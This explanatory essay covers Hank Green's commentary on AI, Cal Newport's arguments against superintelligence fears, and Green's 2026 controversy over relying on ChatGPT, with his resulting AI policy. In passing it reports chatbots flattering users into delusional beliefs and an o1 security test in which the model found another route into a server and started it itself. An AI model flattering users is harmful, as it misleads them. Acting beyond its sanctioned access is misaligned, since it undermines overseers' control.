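Green gives special attention to chatbots that flatter users into delusion. Developers train a model to give answers that people rate as helpful. People tend to like agreement, so the model learns to agree, even when a user's belief is false. Green says strangers write to him about great scientific discoveries they believe they have made with a chatbot's encouragement. He can't diagnose anyone from a message, and some of these people may be mistaken rather than delusional. But the example illustrates the alignment problem well, and it suggests that Green accepts the start of Soares's argument without following it to its conclusion that AI will cause human extinction.

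The loss of entry-level work is less dramatic but may affect more people. Beginners learn by doing paid work such as designing mediocre logos, writing simple database queries and doing basic legal research. If AI does this work more cheaply, employers have little reason to hire beginners, and in five or ten years there may be too few experts. A single company can't easily fix this, because it would pay the full cost of training beginners and its rivals could then hire them away. The forecast assumes that people can't learn the same skills by supervising AI, which nobody has had time to find out.

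On energy, Green again finds that both sides distort the figures. In his account, power companies exaggerate future demand so that the public will pay for new infrastructure, and AI companies understate it. He cares most about households that already struggle with their bills. On truth, he says he has believed AI-generated videos without ever finding out they were AI-generated. He must be guessing, but the guess is reasonable and follows from his 2024 argument that people rarely examine what they have no reason to suspect.

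Green concludes that the worst danger is the power of a few companies to define reality. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta run the chatbots, and in some cases the recommendation systems, through which billions of people learn about the world. Social media split audiences into many groups with different beliefs, but he thinks AI will narrow that range because so many people will ask the same few models. His example is Elon Musk, who has said openly that xAI's chatbot, Grok, will encourage people to have more babies. Owners could use their existing technology this way even if AI never develops goals of its own. The danger depends on the number of companies staying small, and the guest in the second half of the video expected that number to grow.

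### Cal Newport's case

That guest was Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology and attention. He compares the largest models to Formula 1 cars, which are impressive but impractical. He expects the profits to come from small, specialised models, some of which will run on phones. Because these will be cheap to build, he thinks new companies can enter the market and today's leaders will lose their advantage. If Newport is right, what Green fears most is less likely to happen.

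Newport's evidence was that making models larger had stopped working. OpenAI's Orion was five to ten times the size of GPT-4 but not proportionally better, and Meta and xAI had similar disappointments. The companies then turned to reasoning models, which spend more time working through a problem before answering. This was a reasonable account of 2024 and early 2025.

The forecast has not held up, because AI models kept improving quickly through 2026. Better methods may explain much of that improvement, so Newport could still be right that size alone was not enough. But small models have not overtaken general-purpose ones, which are still the strongest as of December 2026.

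Newport made a separate argument against worrying about superintelligence in autumn 2025, after hearing an interview with Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagines a scientist lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first want to know why anyone expects to clone one. Newport says Yudkowsky similarly never explains how people will build a superintelligence. The usual answer is that an AI slightly smarter than people would build a smarter one, and so on. Newport calls this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" because nobody knew how to build the first AI in the chain, and coding models of the time struggled with anything beyond simple demonstrations.

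A safety researcher who also doubts that language models lead to superintelligence gave a good reply in a comment on the essay. Lectures on fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and some founders of the field thought it could kill everyone. Human brains show that something more capable than a language model is physically possible, and twenty years is long enough for researchers to invent new methods. Newport's point about coding is also outdated. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Coding, the first step toward self-improvement, no longer looks like a trick, though this doesn't prove that self-improvement will run away.

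In the podcast episode *The Case Against Superintelligence*, Newport also disputes the evidence that people can't control today's AI. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server and read a file. The server had failed to start, so the system searched the network, found another way in and started the server itself. Newport replies that a language model can only produce the next word, and that the actions are taken by an *agent*, a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. This description is accurate and a useful corrective to talk of machines with wills, but it is not very reassuring, because companies sell agents, and an agent can do damage whichever part of it made the decision.

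### Sanders, Mythos and Green's own view

Green's interview with Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, added a political side of the debate that Soares and Newport did not represent. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Sanders had recently appeared in a popular video about the threat of superhuman AI. Along with labour unions and conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, he had also endorsed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge and for AI companies to be accountable.

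Green also made a 2026 video about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. His guest was the host of a cybersecurity podcast. Some viewers liked having Green ask an ordinary person's questions and an expert answer them. Another viewer loved his work but thought his AI videos were "always a miss".

Green gave his own opinion in his April 2026 statement to The Washington Post. The Post's reporters wrote in their article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. Green went a little further, saying that he took all these points of view seriously but leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The only reason he offered was his temperament: "I'm a very optimistic person!" He also called the technology "very weird".

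## Green's use of ChatGPT and his AI policy, summer 2026 onward

In late July 2026, many of Green's viewers began to suspect that a chatbot had written one of his scripts. He denied it but admitted that he had relied heavily on ChatGPT for research. Within ten days he had apologised, announced a break from some of his projects and published rules for his use of AI.

### "I appreciate the pushback"

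The controversy over Green's use of AI began with a graphic in "You Have Never Seen a Normal Star", a video he posted to his personal channel on 22 July. According to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy*, the graphic, about how a sphere's volume grows with its radius, was clearly AI-generated and its mathematics was wrong. Green apologised, said he had found the image online while in a rush, and cut that part of the video.

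A week later, on 29 July, Complexly published an episode of "Ask Hank Anything" about human language, with the creator SoupyTime as guest. During a cutaway to "future Hank", Green said "A better way to say it, and I appreciate the pushback", then called words a human invention. Pearl (2026) explained in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* that chatbots often use this phrase after a user corrects them. The clip went viral. Viewers had reason to be suspicious because a Canadian lawmaker had been caught in a similar incident days before.

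Green replied on X that he had not been reading text written by a chatbot. He said the phrase was unscripted and meant for SoupyTime. He accepted that the video had an "AI feel" and said he had been "under a ton of pressure" to make it. He wrote, "I was relying too much on generated notes." Many people did not believe him, and he deleted the post.

By 1 August he had written a much longer explanation on a Reddit forum for the brothers' fans, who call themselves nerdfighters. He was "mortified" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m mortified’*). He said he used AI to find papers and other resources, and that viewers still got his own opinions. He also said he had relied on it too heavily, and that the "dopamine" he got from using language models and doing more and more was not healthy. His wife and his brother had told him much the same.

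Green also restated his views on AI in the apology. In the extract printed in *If Even Hank Green Uses AI, What Hope Is There* (Donaldson, 2026), he called himself "not a pure AI-hater". He said he was deeply disturbed by how companies trained their models, and worried about the climate and how fast these companies were gathering economic power. He thought it made sense for his audience to disagree with him about using AI, and added that they were "more likely to be right than I am".

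Green paused his two online word games, Smush and 4×3. Rogelberg wrote that Green also planned to pause his personal channel, but Pearl wrote that he would update it less often. He kept posting to vlogbrothers, where he presented his AI policy on Friday 7 August.

### Did a chatbot write the line?

Some reports claim more AI use than Green admitted. UTS states that he accidentally read out AI phrasing left in a script, and that he admitted relying on generative AI for script writing. *YouTuber Hank Green Apologises After Admitting His ChatGPT Use* (Kanchwala, 2026) refers to "an AI-assisted script". UTS offers no script or other evidence for its account, and in the passages reporters quoted from his posts, Green admits only to using AI for research and notes.

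Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* treats it as settled that the line was Green's own, apparently based only on his word. Plagiarism Today considers the question unresolved, because a phrase typical of chatbots doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote it. Its writer has overused parentheses for 30 years, and people now take those for a sign of AI too.

Plagiarism Today's view seems right. Thanking a guest for pushback is natural, but Green did it in a cutaway, where the phrase seemed unprompted, and he had generated notes for the video. He also wrote that he had been moving so fast that "my own process isn't actually clear to me", so he could be honest and still be wrong about where the phrase came from.

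He may also have picked up the phrase from ChatGPT without copying it. Daphne Ippolito, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that people who rely on AI for their writing start to talk like it, even when they are saying what they really think. The journalist Alex Shultz thought that if Green was telling the truth, he was "emulating the cadence of a chatbot, which is probably worse" than lying. That is too harsh, because people pick up phrases from whatever they read and hear, and doing so deceives nobody about who wrote a script.

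### How research can shape a video

Green's apology suggests that using ChatGPT for research was a bigger problem than the origin of one line. ChatGPT had quickly found him papers he hadn't known about, but he felt that relying on it had taken away "the freedom to find all of my own ways into and around a topic".

Suppose a presenter is making a video about what a word is. He asks a chatbot for the important research, and it gives him six papers, four of them about how children learn to speak. He reads all six, checks his facts and writes every sentence himself. The video will still probably be about children, because most of his sources were, and he may never come across the research on sign languages that the chatbot left out. Fact-checking wouldn't catch the omission, because it only looks for false statements. Generated notes have a stronger effect, since they also suggest what to emphasise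 and in what order.

Search engines and human assistants also select material, but a search engine's long list shows that there is more to read, while a chatbot's tidy summary makes it easy to stop. Many presenters also use the same few chatbots, so they may all start from the same papers. Green had worried about this kind of narrowing in "This is Going to be Very Messy", though he was thinking of the public rather than himself.

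The science communicators who spoke to Scientific American were much warier of letting AI write for the public than of using it behind the scenes. Kanta Dihal, who teaches science communication at Imperial College London, said a system that filters new research is useful because it is almost impossible to keep up at a human pace. Joe Hanson, who hosts *Be Smart* on PBS, has used AI to get through complicated subjects. By these standards, the way Green says he used AI was fairly ordinary, and his mistake was using it too much.

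Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist, uses AI for coding and for understanding her audience's interests, but she prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her expertise. This is probably the best answer to the problem Green described. A specialist can tell a presenter that he is asking the wrong question, or that people in the field no longer trust a famous result. Asking a specialist takes longer than asking ChatGPT, but Green would find it easier than most people to reach one.

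Hanson doubts that one rule could suit every communicator. He thinks communicators should be honest with their audiences about AI and decide whether to use it based on the reaction. That is reasonable, but it only works if audiences know about the AI use, and many of Green's viewers seem to have learned how much he used ChatGPT only because of four odd words.

### The policy

Green had already said, in Digiday's *Why YouTube and TikTok creators aren’t going all-in on AI-generated videos*, that any words ChatGPT wrote in a script were "a failure of the policy". The article is undated but appears to have been online by late 2025. Green broke this standard if he read out a chatbot's words in the July video. If his account of the video is true, it met the standard and still upset his audience, so the standard was too narrow.

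The new policy has five rules, which UTS reproduces:

1. "No portion of any script will be written, edited, or outlined" by a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT.
2. "The thesis of a video will always originate with a human." This comes closest to the problem Green described on Reddit.
3. "No image or music in a video will be generated by AI." When one gets in by accident, as the sphere graphic did, Green will do his best to take it out.
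4. "LLM outputs will never be trusted as a source." Green can still ask a chatbot where to look.
5. "Informational / educational videos will contain links to primary sources in the description."

The ban on outlining is the most important addition, because an outline largely determines what a video covers. But the rules don't mention notes, and Green can still use ChatGPT to find papers. The rules are therefore strictest about letting a chatbot write his scripts, which he denies doing, and looser about the research habit he admitted to. They also don't require him to tell viewers when AI has helped with his research, although Hanson's advice seems to call for that disclosure.

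Viewers can check the links, and sometimes the images, but they have to trust Green on the rest. The links will show which papers he used, which makes his claims easier to check, but they won't show which papers a chatbot left out.

UTS points out that neither YouTube nor any regulator forces creators to adopt standards like these. Audiences and other creators apply the pressure, and it can work. Johnny Harris, a YouTuber who used to work at Vox, began linking to his sources after several other channels published videos checking his facts. Adam Ragusea, who has more than 2.5 million subscribers, said Green's case was a chance to examine how fact-based channels set and enforce their standards. Marina Bolotnikova of Vox argued in WNYC's *Your Personal AI Policy* that everyone needs their own AI policy.

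### Trust, overwork and purity

Donaldson argues that an admission like Green's makes it nearly impossible for people to trust him again. Green's career rests on his words, and viewers may now go back through two years of videos and wonder whether each small slip came from ChatGPT. In 2025, Green and SciShow apologised for how he presented knitting in an episode, and most people put the problem down to human error. After the July video, several people asked whether AI had written that episode too, and Green said it had not. Plagiarism Today observes that people forgive human mistakes much more readily than AI's.

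Green's use of ChatGPT raises a slightly different question about his standing as a guide to AI. It is unclear when he began to rely on it, so viewers can't tell whether he used it to research his videos about OpenAI's finances and its claims about water. They could check the evidence in those videos, but many people watch Green to avoid doing that work. However, he now has first-hand experience of something he had warned about, because he used a chatbot more than he thought was good for him despite knowing more than most people about how chatbots please their users.

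Lindsay (2026), in *Hank Green’s problem is not with AI*, thinks this misreads the apology. One headline said Green had confessed to an "AI addiction", which he never did. Lindsay emphasises Green's phrase "doing more and more and more and more" and concludes that his real problem is burnout. There is good evidence for this. In the deleted post, Green said he had overcommitted himself, and on Reddit he described rushing out small videos to get to more important work. Fortune (2025) had quoted him as saying that he writes "almost all of the time". In an interview with YouTube, he called launching an app a "two-way door" because he could withdraw it if it became too much work, and pausing the games was a chance to do that.

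Lindsay is probably right about the cause, but overwork and AI are hard to separate. ChatGPT helped Green take on more than he could do well, and without it he might have had to drop something sooner. The journalist Matthew Zeitlin said that Green "was actually experiencing AI-assisted productivity increases", which is what AI companies promise their customers. Overwork is also a familiar excuse. The writer at Plagiarism Today has heard it from outright plagiarists and found it scary to hear from Green, though Green's conduct was much less serious.

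Others blame the audience. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* argues that AI has become a "purity test" in creative work, with people treating the use of a chatbot to guide one's thinking the same as having it generate the whole work. Neither denying AI use nor disclosing it offers much protection. The article's other main example is Jerry Falade, a novelist whose $2 million book deal collapsed amid rumours that he had used AI, which he denied. Donaldson noted that the few people to suffer consequences over suspected AI use have not been white, and predicted that Green would lose no business.

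Green's case fits the purity test only in part. One fan wrote that the community would never accept AI, whether or not it had valid uses, and another called the affair "disgusting". But many fans supported him, and Pearl found most of the negative comments ambivalent. Green had also admitted relying on AI too much, so his critics were responding to more than a hint of it. And Complexly had been telling viewers that its videos were "painstakingly human-made", so viewers could fairly ask whether that was true.

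Cobb (2026) reports in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that by late August, other creators and the companies that work with them were reconsidering their use of AI. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Green has resumed regular videos on his personal channel or what he has published about AI since September.
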